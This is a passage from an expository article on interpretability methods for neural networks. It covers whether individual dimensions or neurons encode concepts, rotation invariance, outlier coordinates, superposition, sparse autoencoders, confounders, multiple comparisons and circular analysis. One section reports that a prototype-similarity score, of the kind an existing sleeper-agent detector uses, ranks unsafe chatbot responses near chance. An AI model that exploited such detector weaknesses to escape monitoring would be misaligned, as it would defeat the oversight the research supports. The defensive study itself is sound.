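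Mehrafarin and Konstas measured this instability by training each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, and 0.99 in both models for the mean differences. The gap can be larger when the two sets of examples differ in topic. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), the agreement between directions from two halves of the topics was 0.72 for mean differences and 0.18 for probe weights in one model's English data. For several other combinations of model and language, however, the uncertainty interval for the gap included zero. The comparison also used the layers at which mean differences agreed best, which favours that method.

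With thousands of dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse at all. Sadeghi and Becker handle this by adding a constant λ to every variance:

w is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the correlations matter less and the weights approach the mean difference. Setting λ = 1 in the two cases above changes the weights from (2.78, −2.22) to (0.60, −0.24), and from (1, 0) to (0.40, 0.24). In the second case, a dimension that the original classifier ignored now has more than half the weight of the other. Whether "the classifier" relies on a dimension can thus depend on a setting that the researcher chose.

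Some evidence also suggests that the mean difference is closer to what affects a model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker added various directions to the internal vectors of three language models to make their outputs more truthful or more positive. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best were at least as close to the mean difference as those that classified best. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) likewise reports that mean differences classify about as accurately as logistic regression and have more influence on a model's outputs. But these experiments changed many coordinates at once, so they don't show that the coordinate with the largest shift matters most. The size of each coordinate's shift also depends on the choice of axes.

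### What a short list leaves out

Karwa and Singh classified negation in BERT almost as well with 11 dimensions as with all 768. This does not mean that the other 757 contain no information about negation.

The dimension that shifts most doesn't necessarily carry the classifier's decision, as an experiment with random deletions shows. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders, which produce embeddings for search and classification, on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. They deleted randomly chosen dimensions and repeated each test with ten different selections. With half the dimensions removed, the encoders kept 95% to 98% of their classification performance. They reported an overall loss of under 10%, but retrieval performance with one encoder, Contriever, fell by almost 13%.

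Takeshita and colleagues explain this by arguing that many dimensions do harm. They deleted one dimension at a time and found that in the encoder E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 deletions slightly improved the average classification score. A random selection would include both helpful and harmful dimensions, so the effects of removing them would partly cancel. The retrieval performance of another encoder, Sentence-T5, rose when they removed only the harmful dimensions, which supports this explanation. However, the individual effects are tiny. E5-large's score stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146 after any single deletion, so some dimensions may look harmful by chance. They also don't explain how harmful dimensions arise.

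A rival explanation is redundancy, meaning that several dimensions carry the same information. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that encoders with more redundant embeddings tolerate losing dimensions better. Takeshita and colleagues disagree because, as they trained two models further, the correlations between dimensions weakened, but vectors cut to half their length kept about the same share of the full performance.

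Deleting dimensions can also reduce accuracy only slightly when none of them is harmful or redundant. Suppose each of 768 independent dimensions shifts by 0.144 standard deviations. Any one of them alone classifies 53% of inputs correctly. For independent dimensions the squares of the standardised shifts add up, so all 768 together have a d of 4 and an accuracy of 98%. Deleting a random half leaves a d of 2.83 and an accuracy of 92%, even though every dimension helps and none duplicates another.

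Even when a short list of dimensions suffices for classification, the other dimensions may also contain the information needed. The list ends when accuracy is high enough, so it can leave out a perfect copy of its first entry. To find out what the other dimensions contain, a researcher has to remove the listed ones and train a new classifier on the rest.

Deleting dimensions lowers accuracy much more on some tasks. Takeshita and colleagues also deleted half the dimensions of the last vector in Llama 3.1 8B, just before the model turns it into scores for the next token. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68% to between 58% and 59%. Accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, fell from 76% to about 1%. A worked solution needs many correct tokens in a row, so small losses at each token can add up to a wrong answer.

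### Large weights and lost accuracy

Even when a large weight indicates reliance, the classifier may lose little accuracy without it. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on the weights inside image classifiers. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, one connection between two units, so their results do not concern coordinates or units in the sense used here.

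Chen and colleagues ranked the weights in two ways, by absolute size and by how much accuracy the network lost when they set that weight alone to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings shared only slightly more than a quarter of their weights, compared with the tenth that unrelated rankings would share. Part of the disagreement is probably noise. The researchers acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network hardly changes its accuracy, so the second ranking is unreliable for the larger networks.

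Changing many large weights at once had a much greater effect. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, lowered accuracy on one dataset by 45 percentage points. The same change to a random 10% lowered it by 6 points. In another experiment, groups of weights were set to zero and held there while the rest of the network was retrained. In the two larger networks, removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights did lasting damage. When other groups within the top 10% were removed, retraining restored almost all of the accuracy.

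## Does a single coordinate have a meaning of its own?

Rankings by shift and by weight both depend on the coordinates used in the model. At many points inside a network, one could describe the same vectors using different axes without changing what the network does. A different dimension would then rank first, or several would tie.

### The same classes on rotated axes

Take vectors with four coordinates. Plain sentences average (−1, 0, 0, 0) and negated ones average (1, 0, 0, 0), so the shift is (2, 0, 0, 0). Within each class every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and no two are correlated. The best linear classifier has the weights w = (1, 0, 0, 0). Now multiply every vector by

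R = ½ × [1, 1, 1, 1; 1, −1, 1, −1; 1, 1, −1, −1; 1, −1, −1, 1]

This matrix rotates the vectors and leaves their lengths and the angles between them as they were. The shift becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which still has a length of 2. If we rotate the classifier too, its weights become (½, ½, ½, ½). A sentence with the values (1.4, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2) now has the values (0.9, 0.1, 1.1, 0.7). Its score was 1 × 1.4 = 1.4, and it is now ½ × (0.9 + 0.1 + 1.1 + 0.7) = 1.4. The scores agree for every sentence, because RᵀR is the identity matrix for any rotation, and so

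(Rw)·(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = w·x

The classifier's outputs are identical, yet the one dimension responsible for them has become four equal ones:

| | Original axes, dimension 1 | Original axes, dimensions 2 to 4 | Rotated axes, each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Accuracy from this dimension alone | 84% | 50% | 69% |
| Accuracy after setting only this dimension to its average | 50% | 84% | 81% |

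Ablation results also depend on the axes. Setting dimension 1 to its average ruins the classifier on the original axes, but on the rotated axes, setting any one dimension to its average lowers accuracy by three percentage points.

Rotating the axes can also place any mean difference entirely on one axis, even a difference with 768 equal entries. The direction of the mean difference and how far each vector lies along it do not depend on the choice of axes.

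Some coordinates will also stand out on axes that have no meaning. If we rotate a 768-dimensional shift at random, half of its coordinates will be smaller in magnitude than about 2.4% of its length, while the largest will usually be about 12%. We should therefore expect the top-ranked dimension to shift about five times as much as the median one even on arbitrary axes.

### Where the axes are fixed

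The choice of axes matters when a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the inputs to a layer of MLP neurons would therefore change what the network computes. Researchers call the axes defined by these neurons a privileged basis. This encourages training to align meaningful properties with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

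No nonlinear function acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every block reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Suppose we rotate every vector x in the stream to Rx. If we replace each reading matrix W with WRᵀ, the block receives WRᵀRx = Wx, as before. If we also multiply each writing matrix by R, the network computes the same function with different coordinates.

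Normalisation is a partial exception, because the usual kind, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all axes alike, and their language model learned equally well. When they rotated the trained model, its average prediction error of about 3.02 hardly changed.

BERT uses LayerNorm, so its axes are not completely arbitrary, but nothing comparable to ReLU acts on dimension 544. Averaging over the tokens of a sentence doesn't single out any axes either, because rotating the vectors before averaging gives the same result as rotating their average. A probe can favor certain axes, depending on its penalty. An L2 penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, which a rotation preserves, but the L1 penalty in the example doubles from 1 to 2 when the weight vector is rotated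 from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, ½). A short list of dimensions from an L1 probe therefore partly reflects the axes on which the researcher trained it.

### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch. These findings suggest that training does not treat all axes alike. If it did, large features would spread over many coordinates.

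They also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. For example, a vector of 1,280 coordinates has a kurtosis of about 73 if one coordinate is 20 and the rest are split evenly between 1 and −1. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of a token's vector should look like draws from a normal distribution. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3.

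The outliers remained without LayerNorm, so it was not the cause. Rounding error was another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. The outliers reappeared on the axes the blocks computed in when all blocks shared one rotation, but almost disappeared when each block had its own. Transformers therefore don't need outlier coordinates to work well, and the outliers seem to be a side effect of training.

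This left Adam, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, as the main suspected cause. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 1) therefore changes both weights equally. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), the change follows the gradient exactly. The direction of the change thus depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional and proposed no other cause. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, points out that if one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates them back, plain gradient descent yields the same model as without the rotation, whereas Adam yields a different one.

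Outliers can distort a ranking by raw shift. Suppose an ordinary coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within the classes and shifts by 0.5, while an outlier has a standard deviation of 20 and doesn't shift at all. With 100 sentences per class, the standard error of the outlier's measured shift is 20 × √(2/100), or about 2.8, so chance alone will usually rank it above the ordinary coordinate. Dividing each shift by the coordinate's standard deviation removes this advantage. An outlier that is large but constant doesn't distort the ranking, because its value cancels when we subtract the class averages.

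Dimension 544 probably doesn't rank first just because its values are large. Multiplying a coordinate by ten doesn't change the Wilcoxon test or binned mutual information, which together make up 80% of Karwa and Singh's score, but rotating the coordinates would change both.

### More features than dimensions

Even on the privileged axes of an MLP layer, a neuron may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed. The paper argues that a network can represent more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Its toy network compresses a list of feature values x to a shorter vector Wx and then tries to recover the list as WᵀWx.

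A network can store three features in two dimensions by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. It reads off each feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the vector is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero recovers the correct list (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 occur together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network underestimates both features by half. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. It works better still in high dimensions, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04.

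If feature 1 is negation, ranking the coordinates by shift puts coordinate 1 first, because it shifts by 1 and no other coordinate shifts. But coordinate 1 also falls by 0.5 whenever feature 2 or feature 3 appears, so it doesn't represent negation even though it separates the classes.

Evidence that neurons often encode several concepts moved researchers from neurons to directions, as Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, recount. The most common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that computes

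f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

from a vector x. Here W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are learned, and g is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The list f is usually several times longer than x, and training pushes most of its entries to zero for any given input. The autoencoder then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and a researcher can rank these entries by class-mean shift just as well as coordinates.

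The vector an SAE rebuilds never exactly matches the original, so part of the model's computation stays unexplained. An SAE may also split one concept into several features, or a general feature may fail to activate where a more specific one does. Partly because of these problems, some researchers have returned to studying the model's own coordinates.

### Small circuits of MLP neurons

The best evidence for neurons comes from experiments on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with more than 450,000 MLP neurons. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should continue with "does" and not "do". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons behind this choice. Each sentence had a counterpart in which the subject had the other number ("The athletes that the managers like"). They measured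 the gap between the score of the correct verb form and that of the incorrect one, and gave each neuron an attribution:

attribution = (value for the sentence − value for its counterpart) × gradient of the gap

This resembles the contribution formula for a linear classifier, w_j(x_j − m_j), with the counterpart in place of the average m_j and the gradient in place of the weight w_j. In the version that worked best, RelP, the gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model in which parts of the nonlinear steps are held constant for the given input.

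Arora and colleagues used the attributions only to select neurons, then tested the selection by intervening on the original model. When they kept the roughly 200 neurons with the highest attributions and set all other MLP neurons to their averages, almost all of the gap remained. Ablating only those neurons almost eliminated the gap, and SAE features did no better than neurons in these tests.

The output of an MLP block is a linear transformation of its neurons' values, so it contains no information that the neurons lack. Yet when the researchers used the output's coordinates instead of neurons, with an older attribution method for both, they needed about 100 times as many. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results. One would expect this if the nonlinearity makes the neurons' axes special and the next matrix mixes them.

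A small set of neurons can control a behaviour without each neuron having a meaning of its own. The sentences Arora and colleagues used all follow one of four templates, and none contains computer code, so a neuron that also responds to code will seem to have a single role. The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism, because the model needs its attention blocks to bring information about the subject to the position of the verb. Arora and colleagues left these blocks running when they set the other MLP neurons to their averages.

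A second experiment comes closer to single neurons. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attributions. Another language model had written a description of each neuron from the texts that activate it. They picked 23 neurons with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the values in one group at a time by a chosen factor, which changed the model's first answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

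One neuron in layer 23 is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Rescaling this neuron alone changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is interventional evidence that the neuron has a consistent role in these questions. It doesn't show what the neuron does in other texts, so it isn't enough to call the neuron dedicated to that role.

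### Signs in the residual stream

Nalagatla makes the stronger claim in *Bag of Dims* that the sign of a residual stream coordinate encodes content and its size encodes confidence, although theory does not predict that the coordinate axes are special. In this account, a feature is a set of coordinates with a fixed pattern of signs.

Most of the evidence is observational. Nalagatla ran every token in the vocabulary through four language models, one token at a time, and took 50 examples for each of 175 categories, such as animals and professions. Let p be the share of a category's tokens for which a coordinate is positive, and q the same share for the rest of the vocabulary. The coordinate's score is

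AUC = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

which is 0.5 for a useless coordinate and 1 for a perfect one. In Qwen 3.5-4B, a model with 2,560 coordinates, the best coordinate for a category scored 0.80 on average. Random sets of 50 tokens almost never yielded a coordinate above 0.64, so this is not luck. When Nalagatla instead counted how many coordinates had the expected sign, the average rose to 0.98, and a trained probe added only 0.018.

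A score of 0.80 is still far from enough to show that a coordinate has a meaning of its own. A coordinate with that score could be positive for 80% of animal words and 20% of all others. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, it would then be positive for about 50,000 tokens unrelated to animals. Nalagatla also searched the same model for features without using labels and found 1,500, each with about 897 coordinates, so the average coordinate belongs to more than 500 features.

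Counting signs would work on many other axes too. On randomly rotated axes, the share of coordinates in which two vectors differ in sign is, on average, the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. With thousands of coordinates, the share is usually close to that average, so counting signs is a good substitute for comparing directions. One could test whether the original axes are special by randomly rotating the vectors and checking whether the best single coordinates then separate the classes less well.

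Nalagatla also flipped all the signs of a feature in a late layer of Qwen 3.5-4B, which lowered the scores of the category's tokens by 10 to 14. Flipping equally many random coordinates did almost nothing. The effect required flipping more than about 200 to 500 coordinates, and flipping a single one had no effect. In Gemma 3-4B, Nalagatla flipped the signs in the last layer, which is followed only by normalisation and the output matrix. Reversing coordinates that raise a token's score at that point necessarily lowers the score, so the result is weak evidence about how the model processes the category.

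Nalagatla also argues that models have little need for superposition, because there are 3^D − 1 possible features if each feature can require any of D coordinates to be positive, require it to be negative, or ignore it. But features that occur together still have to share the same coordinates, however many patterns are available. The second argument is that the signs of two coordinates share less than 0.006 bits of information on average, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 bits in toy networks with superposition. However, a toy network with 200 features and 20 coordinates also fell to 0.005 bits, so a low value doesn't rule out superposition.

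### Coordinates with extreme values

Where other researchers treat outliers as a nuisance, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, look for meaning in them. They ranked the residual coordinates of Gemma 2 2B by average size on questions from one school subject, then checked which tokens gave the highest values:

| Coordinate | Biology questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| 334 | 84% biological terms | 53% mathematical terms |
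| 2106 | 73% biological terms | 54% general words |
| 1046 | 44% general words | 34% numbers, 19% variables |

The percentages refer to the 100 tokens with the highest values. Roh and colleagues conclude that coordinate 2106 detects biological terms and that coordinate 334 responds to whatever the topic is. This evidence is observational, and they chose the coordinates to illustrate different roles. The percentages are also hard to judge without knowing how common biological terms are in the biology questions overall. Coordinate 334 has its highest value, 2,048, at the marker that opens the text, where there is no topic yet.

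Their intervention acts on sets of coordinates. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, they took the mean difference between questions the model had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong. They added this difference to the model's vectors, either in full or only in the coordinates with the largest average values. On 50 further questions per subject, the restricted version raised accuracy by an average of 3.09 percentage points (88 more correct answers out of 2,850), and the full version by 1.51 (43 more). The restricted version did better in 34 subjects and worse in 5.

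Roh and colleagues report each method's best accuracy across all the settings they tried. The best of many attempts will often exceed the baseline by a question or two even if the method has no effect, and the restricted version has an extra setting to vary, the number of coordinates. The full version also lowered accuracy in some subjects, including by 8 points in formal logic, so restricting it may have helped only because the model's vectors changed less. A comparison with the same number of random coordinates would show whether the choice of coordinates matters.

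## What else can make a dimension shift between two classes?

Even a dimension that the network uses can shift between two classes for reasons unrelated to the concept the researcher is studying. Suppose most of the negated sentences in a dataset come from customer complaints and most of the others from product descriptions. Every dimension that responds to complaints will then shift, and adding more sentences from the same sources will make the shift look more certain. In a small dataset, a few of 768 dimensions will also shift noticeably by chance. These chance shifts look most convincing when the researcher tests them on the same sentences used to find them.

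### Safe and unsafe responses

A confounder is a property that differs between the classes along with the concept, like the source of the sentences here. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) measured how much confounders can contribute when embeddings are used to recognise unsafe chatbot responses. The method tested scores a new response by its cosine similarity to a "safe prototype", the average embedding of known safe responses. An existing detector of sleeper agents uses a score of this kind. Kadadekar compared the prototype score with one that uses both classes, the dot product of the response's embedding with the difference between the safe and unsafe means.

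The responses came from three collections. People had labelled BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models had labelled Aegis 2.0. Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. The Aegis responses were not matched by prompt. The embeddings came from two sentence encoders and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5.

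The table gives the AUC of each score, which is the probability that a random safe response scores higher than a random unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and the ranges are across the four models.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
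| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |
| Prompt only, same selection of data | 0.522–0.548 | 0.500 | 0.621–0.649 |
| Prompt only, full collection | 0.679–0.731 | 0.741–0.831 | 0.642–0.670 |

The safe prototype, which is the average of the safe responses, performed close to chance on the human-labelled data. On Aegis, unsafe responses tended to be *more* similar to it than safe responses were. This can happen because the two class means point in almost the same direction, with cosines between 0.83 and 0.999. Suppose the safe mean is (0.8, 0.1) and the unsafe mean is (0.9, 0). The dot product with the safe mean is 0.65 for the average safe response and 0.72 for the average unsafe one. The dot product with the difference between the means, (−0.1, 0.1), ranks them correctly, at −0.07 for safe and −0.09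 for unsafe. A high average in one class is therefore not evidence of separation unless the other class has also been measured.

An unlabelled mixture can replace the unsafe class if it contains enough unsafe responses. If their share is π, the safe mean minus the mixture's mean equals π times the difference between the safe and unsafe means. The direction is the same, but sampling error obscures it more easily as π gets smaller. When only 5% of the mixture was unsafe, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.56.

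The prompt is a strong confounder. On the full PKU-SafeRLHF collection, a score computed from the prompts alone reached 0.74 to 0.83, although no prompt appeared in both the training and the test data. For every model, this was higher than the score that the difference of means achieved on matched pairs using the responses. The top-ranked dimensions on the full collection could therefore be ones that respond to the topic of the question. Within the matched pairs, the prompt-only score is exactly 0.5 because both responses have the same prompt.

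Matching the prompts does not equalise response length. In the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, length alone separates the classes with an AUC of 0.595. If the (log) lengths are roughly normally distributed, this corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.34, and a dimension that tracked only length would shift by that much. With 1,743 responses per class, the standard error of d is about 0.03, so this dimension would pass any ordinary significance test.

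The difference of means did better than both length and the twelve style features, so it probably captures something beyond them. But its lead on BeaverTails was small, and twelve features can't cover all of style. It would also make a poor filter. With the threshold set to accept about 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted at most 9.5% of the safe ones on BeaverTails and 15% to 26% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Kadadekar scored whole vectors, so the study doesn't show how much of any single dimension's shift comes from the prompt or from length.

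### Minimal pairs and matched samples

A minimal pair controls for more than a shared prompt does, because the two texts differ in little besides the concept. "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", from Karwa and Singh's paired design, have the same topic, tense and style. But the negated sentence is one word longer and contains the word "not", and either difference could cause a shift. A researcher can control for length by comparing the negated sentence with "The project is very successful". To separate the effect of the word "not" from the effect of negation, the researcher also needs sentences in which "not" doesn't negate the statement, such as "The project is not only successful but also cheap".

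Pairs built from a few templates hold everything else fixed, so a shift found with them may not occur in other kinds of sentences. Samples of real text are more varied, but the classes then differ in ways that nobody recorded. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to avoid both problems with matched sampling. Wilam examined the 147,456 MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and 188 elements of the Python language. For each element, a program generated two sets of prompts. For example, the word "for" begins a loop in one set and appears outside that role in the other, such as in a comment or as part of a name. The program drew names, lengths and surrounding code at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files.

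A neuron's score for an element is the difference between its average values in the two sets, with each value first divided by the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary code at similar positions. All the neurons' scores together form the element's profile. Each score is a standardised class-mean shift, but the standard deviation comes from ordinary code instead of the two classes.

Matching can fail even when a program does it. Wilam wanted the two sets to contain the same accompanying statements, in shares that differed by at most 0.15. For each of the eight elements to which this applied, the largest difference exceeded that limit, ranging from 0.19 to 0.68. Correcting the mismatch changed the profile of "for" about three times as much as drawing new prompts did, and the profile of "with" more than five times as much. Wilam found the failure by counting these statements in the finished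 prompts, which would not have revealed a confounder that nobody thought to count.

### The largest shift among 768

Now suppose there are no confounders and no true differences either. A researcher measures 768 independent dimensions on 50 sentences per class. Each d then varies around zero with a standard error of

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

On average, 768 × 0.05, or about 38, of the dimensions will have a p-value below 0.05. The probability that all 768 stay within c standard errors of zero is

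(2Φ(c) − 1)^768

This equals one half when c is 3.32, so the median of the largest |d| is 3.32 × 0.2, or about 0.66. A dimension with that d appears to classify 63% of the sentences correctly, but its true accuracy is 50%.

With the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by 768, a dimension needs a |d| of about 0.80 to count as significant. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. (These figures use the normal distribution. With the exact t-distribution, 0.66 becomes 0.68 and 0.80 becomes 0.83.)

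Correlations between dimensions make the number of false alarms vary more from study to study. In the extreme case, all 768 dimensions are copies of one another. The median of the largest |d| is then only 0.13. Nineteen times out of twenty, no dimension has a p-value below 0.05, and otherwise all of them do. The average number of false alarms is still 38, but we can learn little from the number in any one study. The Bonferroni threshold remains valid but is stricter than necessary.

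More data reduces chance shifts but not shifts caused by a confounder. With 1,000 sentences per class, the median of the largest |d| falls to 0.15 and the Bonferroni threshold to 0.18.

These calculations assume that the sentences are independent of each other. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the error of treating related observations as independent. In a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers made this error, and another 36% may have done so. The 50 sentences in a class might come from five templates, with ten sentences each and different templates for the other class. If the template accounts for half of a dimension's variance within a class, the 50 sentences are worth only

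50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 9

independent ones. The standard error of d rises from 0.2 to about 0.47, and a d of 0.80 is no longer remarkable.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Researchers often pick the dimensions that best separate the classes and then report how well they separate them. If they use the same sentences for both steps, they will overestimate the separation. In the example without any true differences, a classifier that combines the ten dimensions with the largest shifts would seem to be about 80% accurate. Even if the researcher then trains it on half of the sentences and tests it on the other half, it would still score around 75%, because the researcher also used the test half to choose the dimensions.

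Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, and it did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

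When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Circular analysis had therefore produced a false finding for the task and inflated the accuracy for the type of object.

Correcting for multiple tests during selection does not prevent bias if the same data are then used to test the selected dimension. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave a brain region equal activity in conditions A and B and none in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then tested A against B on the same data. The test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected, because selection had favoured voxels whose noise happened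 to be high in condition A. For the same reason, the top-ranked dimension's d will usually be an overestimate even if the dimension does shift.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 42% contained at least one circular analysis. A paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all the affected papers were wrong.

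The remedy is to choose dimensions on one part of the data and measure their shift and accuracy on another. Every choice counts as selection, including the layer and the number of dimensions. Related examples, such as the two sentences of a pair, have to stay in the same part. But held-out data from the same source will not reveal a confounder, because the confounder is present there too. For example, Kadadekar's prompt-only scores were high on held-out prompts.

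### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can also estimate what chance can produce by shuffling the class labels and repeating the whole analysis, including the selection. They might do this 1,000 times, record the largest |d| each time, and accept only dimensions whose real |d| exceeds 95% of these values. Because shuffling leaves the vectors unchanged, the threshold reflects the correlations between dimensions. Wilam ran this kind of check on 31 Python elements and found that, at the layer tested, the real profiles were at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

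Ordinary shuffling can't detect a confounder, because it also breaks the link between the label and the confounder. If the confounder is known, one can shuffle labels only among examples that share its value. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this for their probes of step-by-step reasoning, shuffling labels among vectors from the same step. Vectors from early steps led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have done well just by recognising the step. Control probes trained on the shuffled labels could still use the step. At the layers the researchers focused on, all 50 real probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen.

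Rankings taken from a probe raise a further problem, since a probe can memorise. A linear classifier with 100 dimensions can almost always separate 100 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Testing on new sentences exposes this unless the probe has memorised words that recur in them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation of words. They trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

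They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe's extra 0.1 points may therefore come from memorisation. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). The first layer may simply make it easier to recognise the word.

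Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random labels can be attributed to the probe alone. This is hardly a problem for a single dimension, because one threshold can memorise almost nothing.

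### Stability under resampling

A dimension that ranks first in one sample should also rank high in another. If new data is expensive, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which creates a new dataset of the same size by drawing examples from the original at random, with replacement. Ranking the dimensions on many such datasets shows how often a dimension stays near the top.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the bootstrap to the reverse search, in which one starts with a neuron and looks for the concept that fits it best. They tested two methods of naming neurons on three image classifiers. The percentages show how often, on average, a neuron's most frequent name came up across the resampled datasets:

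| Image classifier | Names from CLIP-Dissect | Names from NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

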